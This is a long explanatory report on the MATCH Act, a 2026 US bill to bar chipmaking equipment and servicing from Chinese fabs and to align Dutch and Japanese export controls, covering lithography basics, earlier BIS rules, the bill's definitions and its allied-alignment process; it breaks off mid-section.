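# The MATCH Act and the November 2026 push in Congress to limit China's access to chipmaking equipment

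## Chipmaking machines and export controls before the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) is a bill in the US Congress that would restrict the sale of chipmaking machines to China and their servicing there, which would affect what chips China can produce for itself. It would also press the allied countries that build such machines, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt the same restrictions. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. On November 10, 2026, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called on Congress to pass it along with two bills on AI chips, as AsiaOne reported in *US lawmakers push China chip rules after Nvidia CEO allegations* (2026). His call followed a scandal over the alleged ties of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a Chinese spy. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations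 likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track their advanced chips to combat smuggling. As of December 6, 2026, the MATCH Act had not become law.

### From wafer to chip

Modern fabs (chip factories) make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimeters across. They build hundreds of identical chips on each wafer at once, layer by layer. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a film of metal, insulator or silicon, sometimes only a few atoms thick. A second machine coats the film with a light-sensitive material called resist. A lithography machine then shines light through lenses or off mirrors to project a shrunken image of the circuit pattern from a mask onto the resist. A developing chemical washes away part of the resist, leaving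 parts of the film bare, and an etching machine removes those parts, usually with an electrically charged gas. The fab then strips off the remaining resist, cleans and inspects the wafer, and repeats the cycle, which an advanced chip goes through dozens of times.

The whole process takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation of the equipment trade. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and the committee is a bipartisan panel of the House of Representatives.) Five companies hold an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the market:

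- ASML, of the Netherlands, has about 83 percent of the market for lithography machines. It is the only maker of EUV machines, the most advanced kind, which print with extreme ultraviolet light.
- Tokyo Electron, of Japan, makes machines that coat, develop, etch, deposit and clean.
- Applied Materials, of the United States, sells almost every type of machine except lithography.
- Lam Research, also American, specializes in etching, deposition and cleaning.
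- KLA, the third American company, makes the instruments that measure and inspect wafers.

Two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, supply most of the remaining lithography machines, mainly for older kinds of chips. Nikon is ASML's only established rival in DUV immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and are the most advanced lithography machines still sold to China.

It is very hard for new companies to enter this market. An EUV machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars and depends on nearly irreplaceable suppliers. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and wrote in its 2024 annual report that it would effectively have to stop doing business without them. An equipment maker also needs fabs that will run its machines at full volume and report what goes wrong, but fabs prefer machines that already work. China has put an estimated $100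 billion into its chip industry through three rounds of a state fund known as the Big Fund. Even so, the House committee wrote in October 2025 that no Chinese company had yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine. In *New Momentum, Old Problems*, published by the think tank CSIS, Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter put Chinese lithography production at about 1 percent of the country's needs. Chinese companies have done better in other kinds of equipment, and their share of the home market for all types of chipmaking equipment rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023.

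### Advanced chips without EUV machines

China has never received an EUV machine, but Chinese fabs make advanced chips by using DUV immersion machines several times on the same layer.

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the printing process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. A DUV immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers (nm, billionths of a meter). A layer of water between the last lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, compared with less than 1 in air. Its limit in a single exposure is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Standard EUV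 machines use 13.5 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, which gives a theoretical limit of about 10 nm.

Chipmakers describe each generation of chips by a "node", such as 7 nm. The number no longer matches the size of any particular part. The densest wires on a 7 nm chip repeat roughly every 40 nm, which is a half-pitch of 20 nm and well below what a single DUV exposure can print.

Repeated patterning gets around the limit. In the simplest version, the fab splits a dense pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, and then prints and etches the lines in between. Another version needs only one exposure. The fab prints a coarse line, deposits a thin film over its sides and removes the line, leaving two thin walls in its place. Doing this twice gives four. The deposition and etching machines then produce the fine detail, so a chipmaker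 barred only from buying EUV machines can still make dense patterns if it can buy good equipment of the other kinds.

Every extra pass takes time on expensive machines and adds chances for defects. When a fab uses several masks, an error of a few nanometers in lining them up can ruin the chip, so the yield, or share of chips that work, tends to fall. The added time and waste are bearable at 7 nm but increase steeply for more advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in volume with DUV machines alone, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was making 7 nm chips for the technology company Huawei by 2023. ASML told the House committee that its best DUV immersion machines could reach 3 to 5 nm only in combination with advanced deposition and etching equipment, and at a yield that "would likely be economically unjustifiable". ASML had a commercial interest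 in that answer, though it is consistent with the physics. A government might still pay for chips that no private buyer would find worth making.

### How US rules apply to a foreign machine

An export license is permission to ship a controlled item to a particular buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issues these licenses. The policy for judging applications matters as much as the requirement to apply. Officials may weigh each case on its merits, start from a presumption of denial, or refuse every application (a policy of denial).

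The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to send these companies goods that other buyers can often get without one. BIS added SMIC to the list in December 2020, but it can still approve sales to listed companies. For SMIC, it presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below, and judged everything else case by case. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that one equipment maker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without a decision. The other 32 were still pending.

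American goods fall under US rules wherever they are in the world. For goods from foreign factories, BIS has two further tests.

The de minimis threshold is the share of controlled US content above which a foreign product is subject to US rules. For China, it is usually 25 percent of the product's value. Suppose a Dutch company sells a $50 million machine to a Chinese fab. If the machine contains $10 million of controlled American parts, the share is 20 percent, which is below the threshold. If it contains $15 million, the share is 30 percent, and the company may need a US license. BIS can lower the threshold for particular goods, even to zero.

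The foreign direct product rule applies to products based on how they were made, regardless of the value of their American parts. For example, BIS can require a US license for an etching machine made in Malaysia with no American components if the machine contains a chip from a production line that uses American equipment or software. Nearly every complex machine contains a chip, and nearly every chip factory uses some American technology. The House committee concluded that BIS could apply the rule to any foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The main diplomatic question the MATCH Act raises is whether the United States should use that power against companies in friendly countries.

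### The controls of 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad package of export controls on October 7, 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips with military uses. *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes new license requirements for advanced chips and for items used to manufacture them. The package also limited what "US persons" may do, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents and companies, so the rule could stop an American engineer from helping an advanced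 Chinese fab even if no American goods changed hands.

The controls separated advanced-node chips from the rest. The advanced category covers processors and other logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, NAND flash memory (the kind that stores data) with 128 or more layers, and the denser kinds of DRAM, or working memory. The threshold for logic chips is where the industry moved from flat transistors to a more complex three-dimensional shape. AI chips need this level of technology.

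At first these rules restricted American suppliers much more than their foreign competitors. After US diplomacy, Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Later that year the Dutch government, which had already kept EUV machines out of China, restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i.

In October 2023 BIS revised its controls and used the de minimis rule to go further than the Dutch had. It set the threshold at zero for a class of lithography machines, including ASML's older NXT:1970i and 1980i, sold to fabs making advanced-node chips. ASML then needed a US license to send those fabs a machine built in the Netherlands. Other Chinese fabs could still buy the same models. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own license requirement for the two machines and took over the decisions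 from BIS.

The third package came on December 2, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Asia Group, a consultancy, described it in *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) as an attempt to repair the earlier two. BIS placed controls on 24 more types of equipment and three types of software, restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, and added 140 names to the Entity List. Two new foreign direct product rules were the most consequential part for allies. One covered foreign-made equipment bound for China, and the other covered foreign goods for certain companies on the Entity List, which BIS marked with a "Footnote 5". WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, counted nine such companies among the new additions. BIS exempted 33 countries from these rules, including Japan and the Netherlands.

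ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted in *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* that the US government had not substantively updated its chip and equipment controls since December 2024. BIS did issue an "affiliates rule" in September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The government then delayed the rule, as CSIS recorded in 2026.

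Benson and Linafelter also argue that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot act on their own to control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty countries coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Without qualification, that claim is hard to reconcile with the national controls on chipmaking equipment that both governments adopted in 2023 under American pressure. Their more modest claim, that new controls in either country take considerable time and legal work, is easier to accept.

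### The two gaps

The sponsors of the MATCH Act say these controls have two weaknesses. Senator Pete Ricketts' announcement of the Senate version, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), calls them "Entity-Based Gaps" and "Allied Asymmetry".

The first arises because most controls depend on who is buying. The United States bars a few dozen types of machine from all of China, and only advanced production requires them. Most etching, deposition and cleaning machines, and the older DUV immersion machines, are useful for both old and new chips. BIS restricts these only for particular buyers, because a countrywide control would also hit factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances. An unlisted fab can buy them, and may then use them for more advanced work than it declared or pass them to a listed fab.

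Sales of the NXT:1980i fit that worry. Once the Dutch restrictions took hold, Chinese orders for ASML's 2050i and 2100i fell to zero, while orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The buyers said the machines were for older types of chip. China bought 26 percent of the DUV immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024.

Lam Research's sales show a similar pattern. Between 2023 and 2024, its revenue from Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its revenue from all the companies that would be under restrictions by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Several of the newer buyers, including SwaySure and SiEn, have links to Huawei, according to the House committee. BIS listed them only in December 2024, so they could keep stocking up until then. The committee says new companies "may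 have" replaced the blocked ones and bought freely until officials caught up, but it does not allege that Lam or anyone else broke the law. New fabs also place large orders for ordinary reasons, and sales totals cannot show where a machine ended up.

The second gap concerns the allies. Congressman Michael Baumgartner, the bill's House sponsor, complains in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) that they have not fully matched the American measures. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has an equivalent of the Entity List that is as broad, and the December 2024 exemption leaves most ASML and Tokyo Electron exports under the laws of their own countries. In 2024 the three American companies together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were under US restrictions at the time of sale, while Tokyo Electron sold them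 $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The trend in the American companies' sales is less certain. The committee reports in its main text that they fell by 56 percent from 2022 to 2024, but one of its footnotes appears to describe the same sales as roughly steady.

The difference between American and allied rules may matter most for servicing, which includes installing, calibrating, repairing and updating machines and giving technical help with them. According to ChinaTalk, a fab could not run without this work, and ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to swap parts, recalibrate machines and carry out preventive maintenance. Under US rules, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA need a license to service machines at Chinese fabs that make advanced-node chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to do so, even for machines they could no longer sell to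 the same fab.

That freedom may not be complete, as Benson and Linafelter write that the Dutch and Japanese governments have taken steps, often discreet ones, to limit both supply and servicing at advanced Chinese fabs. Outsiders cannot easily measure such steps, and the House committee found no allied measure comparable to the American one. ASML was expanding its Beijing repair center in 2025, according to press reports the committee cites. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for several US licenses that named its Chinese repair subsidiaries together with SwaySure and SiEn. BIS had approved none of them when the committee looked, but ASML needed US permission only for business that falls under US rules.

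At a House hearing in November 2025, witnesses blamed the leakage on insufficient allied controls, weak enforcement and a shortage of staff at BIS, as Medill on the Hill reported in *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). Matching the rules of three countries would not by itself give BIS more staff to enforce them.

### China's purchases from the main suppliers

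The House committee found that customers in China spent $38 billion in 2024 on the products and services of ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the five companies' worldwide revenue. Caixin Global's *U.S. House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025) reports that, by the committee's figures, China supplied as much as 44 percent of revenue at Tokyo Electron and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials. Chinese state-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of the five companies' revenue in China.

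The companies supplied these figures, and the committee assumed they were accurate. It added fiscal years that end in different months, plus a calendar year for one company, so "2024" is approximate. It converted ASML's euros at $1.14, but the euro averaged about $1.08 that year, so ASML's figure is about 5 percent too high. The $38 billion total covers sales to chip facilities located in China, so it probably includes spending by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix on the fabs they own there. It isn't the whole of China's equipment imports, because it leaves out Nikon, Canon and all the smaller suppliers. These limitations don't change the scale of the trade.

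The growth since 2022 is harder to interpret. Some of the suppliers told the committee that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, and that they had made up for this by shipping Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. If so, part of the growth came from clearing a backlog. China's share of ASML's revenue was down to 27 percent in 2025, according to CSIS. This is the only newer figure, and it is consistent with the suppliers' explanation. But stockpiling by Chinese fabs ahead of tighter controls would have produced much the same rise and fall.

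The committee concluded that controls on named buyers had not worked well enough. It recommended countrywide controls on a much wider range of equipment, including the older DUV immersion machines. It wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt these controls, and BIS to impose them through the foreign direct product rule if they did not. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, was an original cosponsor of the MATCH Act, which Baumgartner introduced six months later.

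## The machines, factories and companies the April 2026 bill targets

The MATCH Act would bar certain machines from every buyer in China except existing foreign-owned fabs. It would also cut off certain fabs and company sites from nearly all goods that depend on American technology. The amount of trade the bill would stop depends on what counts as "covered semiconductor manufacturing equipment" and as a "covered facility".

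Both definitions are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which Baumgartner introduced on April 2 as H.R. 8170. A House draft dated March 27 differs only in punctuation and a few trivial words. Later versions were narrower.

The restrictions apply to "countries of concern", which are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add other countries that were in Country Group D:5, the Commerce Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo, on January 1, 2026. In practice the bill is about China, the only one of the five with a large chip industry.

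### The test for covered equipment

The bill covers a machine or component only if it is an "applicable item", meaning something that US export rules cover or could cover. A foreign machine qualifies if it has any controlled American content, or if it contains a chip presumably designed or produced with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every complex machine contains such a chip, so this requirement excludes very little.

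The harder requirement concerns Chinese competition. BIS and the State Department, in coordination with the Energy and Defense Departments, would decide whether any country of concern makes the item "in high volume and with capabilities comparable" to the global market leader's product. If none does, the item is covered. The likely reasoning is that if Chinese fabs can buy an equally good machine at home, a ban reduces foreign suppliers' sales without limiting China's access to the technology.

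Volume could determine whether some machines are covered. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, but that they may process fewer wafers and that Chinese companies would struggle to build enough of them. A foreign etching machine could therefore still count as covered. The agencies would repeat their review every year, but the bill ties the comparison to the date of enactment. On the most natural reading, a Chinese breakthrough a year after enactment would not end the foreign product's coverage.

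### The minimum list

The bill would cover some equipment regardless of what Chinese companies can make. The minimum list begins with all chipmaking equipment, materials and software that already need a license for export "to any destination in a country of concern". The drafters presumably meant items that need a license for every buyer in China. Read literally, the phrase could cover almost all chipmaking equipment, because the United States requires a license to send nearly any of it to Cuba, Iran or North Korea.

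The list then names four types of machine, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics":

- DUV immersion machines of every model.
- Through-silicon-via tools, which etch deep vertical holes through a chip and fill them with metal, so that chips stacked on top of one another can exchange signals. High-bandwidth memory depends on these connections.
- Cryogenic etching machines, which chill the wafer far below freezing so that the gas cuts deep, narrow holes with straight sides. Makers of NAND flash memory use them to cut through many layers of storage cells at once.
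- Cobalt deposition machines, which put cobalt into the smallest wires and contacts of an advanced chip, where copper and tungsten conduct less well than usual.

Overlay is the precision with which a lithography machine aligns a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) divides DUV immersion machines into two groups by overlay. Machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less need a license for every buyer in China, while those between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, including ASML's NXT:1980i, need one only for certain buyers. The bill would bar both groups.

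The bill would change less for cobalt, because BIS already controls most cobalt deposition machines for all of China. The existing countrywide control on via etching covers only machines that cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometers a minute, with depth varying by no more than 2 percent. BIS chose the depth limit to exclude machines for older processes, which the bill would cover. BIS has no separate entry for cryogenic etching. It restricts several machines that cut very deep, narrow holes, including those for DRAM, only for particular buyers.

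The bill would also replace case-by-case review of some license applications with a policy of denial. Even where BIS requires a license for all of China, it can currently judge an application on its merits if the buyer does not make advanced-node chips and no other restriction applies.

### Equipment presumed to be covered

The bill presumes that three more classes of equipment are covered unless the agencies decide otherwise. Each is a numbered entry in the US export rules.

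Entry 3B001 contains machines that make chips, including EUV machines, the more precise DUV immersion machines and many advanced etching, deposition and cleaning machines. Entry 3B002 contains equipment for testing and inspection. BIS created 3B993 in December 2024 for machines that help to make advanced chips but are also useful for older ones. This class includes:

- the 1980i and similar lithography machines
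- machines that heat a wafer above 1,000°C for less than two thousandths of a second, to adjust its electrical properties
- instruments that find defects of 21 nm or smaller
- instruments that measure a wafer's shape or the alignment of its patterns
- add-ons that raise the hourly output of a restricted lithography machine by more than 1 percent

The presumption about 3B993 is probably the bill's largest addition to existing equipment controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had separated these machines from 3B001 because it believed they "do not warrant nationwide license requirements or a presumption of denial". The sponsors argue for overruling BIS because repeated patterning needs good measuring, etching and deposition machines as well as lithography. BIS itself describes overlay as important to making advanced chips with older lithography machines.

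Factories that make chips for cars and appliances also use these machines. The agencies could remove a product from the list only by deciding that it does not meet the definition of covered equipment, which depends on what China can make, regardless of the product's ordinary uses. To remove a cleaning machine they thought harmless, officials would still have to show that a Chinese company made a comparable one in high volume.

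The same test could also reach equipment outside these classes, such as older "dry" DUV machines, which have no layer of water. BIS's two groups of DUV machines include only machines that can print features of 45 nm or less. A dry machine's numerical aperture is below 1, so by the half-pitch formula its smallest feature stays above 0.25 × 193 / 1, or about 48 nm, and it belongs to neither group. The bill does not name dry machines either, but they would seem to meet the test if China still had no commercially viable DUV machine of its own at enactment.

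The bill names no company from an allied country. CSIS considers ASML, Nikon and Canon among the bill's primary targets, which fits the lithography entries. Both 3B001 and 3B993 include the DUV immersion machines of ASML and Nikon, as well as nanoimprint machines, which Canon sells and which press a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it. Tokyo Electron belongs among the targets too, since many advanced etching, deposition and cleaning machines fall into the same classes.

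### Covered facilities

A site can become a covered facility if it is in a country of concern and produces advanced-node chips, which the bill defines as existing US rules do. Any fab that exists on the day the bill becomes law is exempt as long as a company based outside the countries of concern continues to own and operate it. The company's ultimate parent must also be based outside those countries.

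A site can also become a covered facility because of its connections, even if it makes only old and simple chips. The bill covers every site that any of these companies owns or controls, or has ever owned or controlled:

- SMIC
- CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM
- YMTC, its leading maker of NAND flash memory
- Huawei
- Hua Hong, its second-largest contract chipmaker
- any Chinese producer or developer of chipmaking equipment

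Sites under common ownership with these companies are covered as well, and so are sites that manufacture at their direction.

The definition of a covered facility identifies SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only by citing "section 5949(j)(3)(A) or (B)", without naming the law that contains it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) identifies that law as the defense bill for fiscal year 2023. According to Inside Government Contracts' *NDAA Prohibits Government Purchase and Use of Certain Semiconductors* (2023), the section restricts federal purchases of products containing chips from the three companies or their subsidiaries, affiliates or successors.

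Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as restricting five Chinese chip companies by statute. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and YMTC in 2022, and it can currently remove them. Under the bill, an administration would need a new law to lift the restrictions on any of the five until the act expired after five years.

The bill's nonbinding opening statement names all five chip companies and ten equipment makers, including NAURA and AMEC, which make etching and deposition machines, and SMEE, which makes lithography machines. The bill's definition covers every equipment maker based in China or with a parent company there. The bill would go further than current BIS rules, which already require a license for many goods that would help such companies develop or produce chipmaking equipment.

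The restriction on a covered facility applies to all applicable items, whether or not they relate to chipmaking. Read literally, it would bar the facility from obtaining a Japanese air compressor with a chip in its controls.

### Affiliates, joint ventures and research partners

The last part of the definition is much broader. It adds any subsidiary, affiliate or successor of one of these companies, and any entity that has a joint venture, teaming agreement, joint research or development agreement, technology transfer or collaboration agreement, or "other similar type of arrangement" with one of them. Every site that such an entity owns or controls is a covered facility.

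Suppose a German company owns a fab in Dresden and has a joint development agreement for car chips with Hua Hong, one of the companies named in the bill. Taken literally, the bill makes the Dresden fab a covered facility. This part of the definition doesn't require the site to be in China, and the exemption for foreign-owned fabs applies only to sites covered for making advanced-node chips. If the Netherlands had not adopted matching controls, US agencies would have to prohibit Dutch exports to the fab.

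The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. The clause contains at least one mistake, a reference to companies described in "paragraph (10)(B)", which does not exist and should evidently be (8)(B). Agencies might also limit the damage by citing a different provision, which calls for comprehensive US restrictions on covered facilities "in countries of concern". But the House text has no such limit in the definition itself or in the instruction to stop exports from allied countries.

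The clause could cover many fabs in China that make only older chips, because toolmakers need to test and improve their machines in working fabs. A fab that helps NAURA refine an etching machine under a joint development agreement would become a covered facility, even if it made only chips for washing machines. An ordinary purchase from NAURA is not on the list of arrangements, though the phrase "other similar type" leaves room for dispute. The bill's supporters may see this reach as an advantage, because a Chinese fab could not help domestic toolmakers without risking its foreign supplies. But the clause would also penalize fabs for connections that may have nothing to do with advanced chips.

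A fab that SMIC sold years ago would still be a covered facility under its new owner, because the bill's definition includes any site that "is or ever has been" under SMIC's ownership or control.

### Servicing

The bill defines servicing as any in-person or remote servicing of equipment or components. Examples include installation, calibration, repair, refurbishing, testing, software updates, training, customization, technical assistance, troubleshooting, adjustments to the manufacturing process and the transfer of best practices for maintenance.

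Servicing would include an engineer explaining by phone how to clear a fault, or advising on settings to help a fab raise its yield, even if the machine is working properly. The agencies would have to refuse a license to service any applicable item at a covered facility, including equipment the fab bought legally years earlier.

### One machine and three buyers

The NXT:1980i shows how the definitions work together. Its light comes from an excimer laser, which wears out and has to be replaced. The table shows how the bill, read most literally, would treat a new machine, a replacement laser and the engineer who would install the laser.

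| Buyer | New machine | Replacement laser | Repair engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC fab | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese maker of older chips, with no ties to the targeted companies | Barred | Depends on the agencies' decision | Barred |
| Existing foreign-owned fab in China | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt |

Every SMIC fab would be a covered facility because SMIC owns it. ASML already needs a Dutch license to export a 1980i, and US controls on the machine have focused on fabs that make advanced-node chips. The present rules let a government treat SMIC's fabs for older chips more leniently, and the bill would end that leniency.

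The change for parts and labor would be greater. ASML engineers can still work at advanced Chinese fabs today, but under the bill they could not visit an SMIC fab or help it remotely.

The bill seems to bar covered facilities from receiving the laser from either Cymer, which ASML owns, or the Japanese company Gigaphoton, though ChinaTalk considers the text too vague to settle the question. A laser whose controls contain a chip is an applicable item, and the bill would bar every applicable item from a covered facility. It is less certain how strictly officials would enforce this against a parts supplier.

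The second buyer is a Chinese company that makes chips for household appliances. It is not on any US list and has no agreement with any of the companies the bill targets, so its fab is not a covered facility. It can currently buy a 1980i if the Dutch government approves, because the United States restricts that model only for certain buyers. The bill would bar the sale because all DUV immersion machines are on the minimum list.

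The laser is a harder case. The minimum list includes immersion machines but not their parts. In BIS's December 2024 wording, entry 3B001 includes specially designed components, but 3B993, which covers the 1980i, has no such general phrase. The agencies would have to apply the test of Chinese competition to the laser. Their answer might depend on Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company that ChinaTalk mentions as a possible alternative supplier.

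The engineer's position rests on the definition of a countrywide control, which covers servicing as well as exports and makes no exception for machines already in use. On that reading, the appliance-chip maker would lose ASML's help with immersion machines it had bought lawfully. A milder reading is arguable, because the agencies would have to certify to Congress each year that the controls were in place, and that certification mentions servicing only at covered facilities. Even on the strict reading, the appliance-chip maker could still get help with equipment that is not covered, but an SMIC fab could not.

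The third buyer is a fab that Samsung or SK Hynix already owns and operates in China. The bill would exempt it from the definition of a covered facility, even if it made advanced-node memory chips, and would allow exports of covered equipment to it. Existing US license requirements would still apply, because the exemption limits only the bill's own restrictions. The exemption from countrywide controls mentions "exports" but not servicing. The drafters probably meant to exempt both, since the fab could not use a machine for long without maintenance.

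The exemption would end if a Chinese company bought the fab, and it would not apply to a fab built after enactment. It might not apply to a new building on an existing site either, if the Bureau of Industry and Security took the same approach as in its December 2024 rule. That rule treats each building as a separate facility, with special treatment for connected buildings where production runs from one to the next. A foreign owner could also lose its protection by signing a research agreement with Huawei or a Chinese toolmaker, because the bill would then cover its fabs through that connection.

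## How the April 2026 bill would bring allied controls into line

The April bill would restrict American suppliers whatever other governments did, but would restrict foreign suppliers in stages. The United States would first ask the governments of the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt matching restrictions. After 150 days, it would impose its own restrictions on exports from any country that had not done so. These stages are in H.R. 8170 as Baumgartner introduced it in the U.S. House, and later versions changed some terms.

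### The first 150 days

As soon as the bill became law, BIS and the State Department would start talks with every allied supplier country. They would ask each one for a countrywide control on covered equipment. They would also ask it to require a license for sending any applicable item to a covered facility or servicing such an item there, and to deny every license application. Applicable items include nearly every product with a chip in it.

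An allied supplier country is any country that makes covered equipment and is not a country of concern. Covered equipment includes components, so a country that makes only parts can qualify. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia would probably qualify too, since companies build chipmaking machines or parts in all four.

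By day 60 the agencies would have to send a list of all covered equipment and facilities to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The bill doesn't require them to publish the list or share it with allies. Allied governments would presumably learn its contents in the talks, but they might then have only 90 days to write rules for anything beyond the bill's minimum list.

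By day 90 the agencies would have to brief members of the same committees on the talks. The agencies would identify the countries that still lacked either kind of control, describe what the United States had done or planned to do about it, and assess possible incentives. The House text doesn't suggest any incentives. The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), emphasizes incentives more and describes a diplomatic agreement as the best way to align controls.

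By day 150, the agencies would also have to publish regulations that put all American-made covered equipment under countrywide controls and subject covered facilities in China to "comprehensive U.S. restrictions", a phrase the bill doesn't define. By the same day, they would have to either certify to Congress that all allied supplier countries had implemented matching controls or give it a list of those that had not. The export restrictions that followed would apply only to the listed countries.

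Supporters have sometimes described this choice differently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) says that the agencies could instead certify that diplomacy had been exhausted and that more delay would harm national security. The Senate bill requires that finding for each country. The House text has a heading about the "exhaustion of diplomatic recourse", but under that text the agencies could list a country without showing how hard they had tried to persuade it.

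### What would count as matching controls

An ally would not have to copy American rules, because the House text also accepts "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". This matters because the three countries' systems differ. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Japan's 2023 controls require a license for every destination, without singling out China, and that Dutch officials judge applications case by case. If the Dutch government refused every application to sell a DUV immersion machine to a Chinese-owned fab, the result would be the same as under an American policy of denial, even if no Dutch law mentioned China. An unannounced practice of refusal might also qualify as a "licensing policy", which would suit governments that prefer to act discreetly.

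The restrictions on covered facilities would be harder to match. The Netherlands would have to stop Dutch companies from sending nearly anything with a chip in it, including ordinary office equipment, to a Huawei or SMIC site. The United States can do this through its Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that allies often have no equivalent of that list or of the foreign direct product rule. It also finds that they can generally introduce some controls on advanced chips and related equipment outside the multilateral agreements, so a lack of legal authority does not fully explain the gaps. On that evidence, the Dutch and Japanese governments could probably tighten controls on lithography machines under their present laws, but they might need new laws to impose a near-total embargo on named Chinese companies.

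A rule that covers only exports could miss servicing, because a Dutch engineer who repairs a machine in Shanghai with parts already in China may not be exporting any goods. The bill's definition of a countrywide control includes servicing, so an ally would have to restrict it for covered equipment. For everything else at a covered facility, the bill mentions servicing in its paragraph on diplomacy but not in its paragraph on certification.

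The certification paragraph has a larger drafting error. It calls for a policy of denial on "all applicable items" without limiting it to exports to covered facilities. Read literally, it would require an ally to refuse to export almost any electronic product to anyone. The agencies would surely follow the narrower wording in the diplomacy paragraph.

An ally must have "implemented" its controls by the deadline, so a promise or a draft law would not be enough. BIS and the State Department would judge whether the controls had the same practical effect, but the bill gives them no criteria for doing so, such as the number of licenses refused or machines shipped.

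### What would happen to a listed country

If the agencies could not certify every country, they would have to issue further regulations. These would place covered equipment from the listed countries under US countrywide controls and prohibit exports of all applicable items from those countries to covered facilities. The regulations would also require a US license for servicing at covered facilities, with a policy of denial.

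The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted 33 countries from its December 2024 rules on foreign-made equipment because their governments belong to multilateral export control agreements and have the authority to control the most important equipment. *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists these countries, which include Germany but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. For some of the most advanced machines, BIS also exempts exports from any other country with equivalent controls. The MATCH Act would apply a similar condition to all countries. To escape US restrictions, the Netherlands would have to use its authority to match them, because having that authority would no longer be enough.

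The agencies could control a listed country's equipment in two ways, separately or together. The direct way is to claim jurisdiction over the finished machine. ASML would then need a BIS license to ship a DUV immersion machine from the Netherlands to a Chinese-owned fab, and BIS would deny the application.

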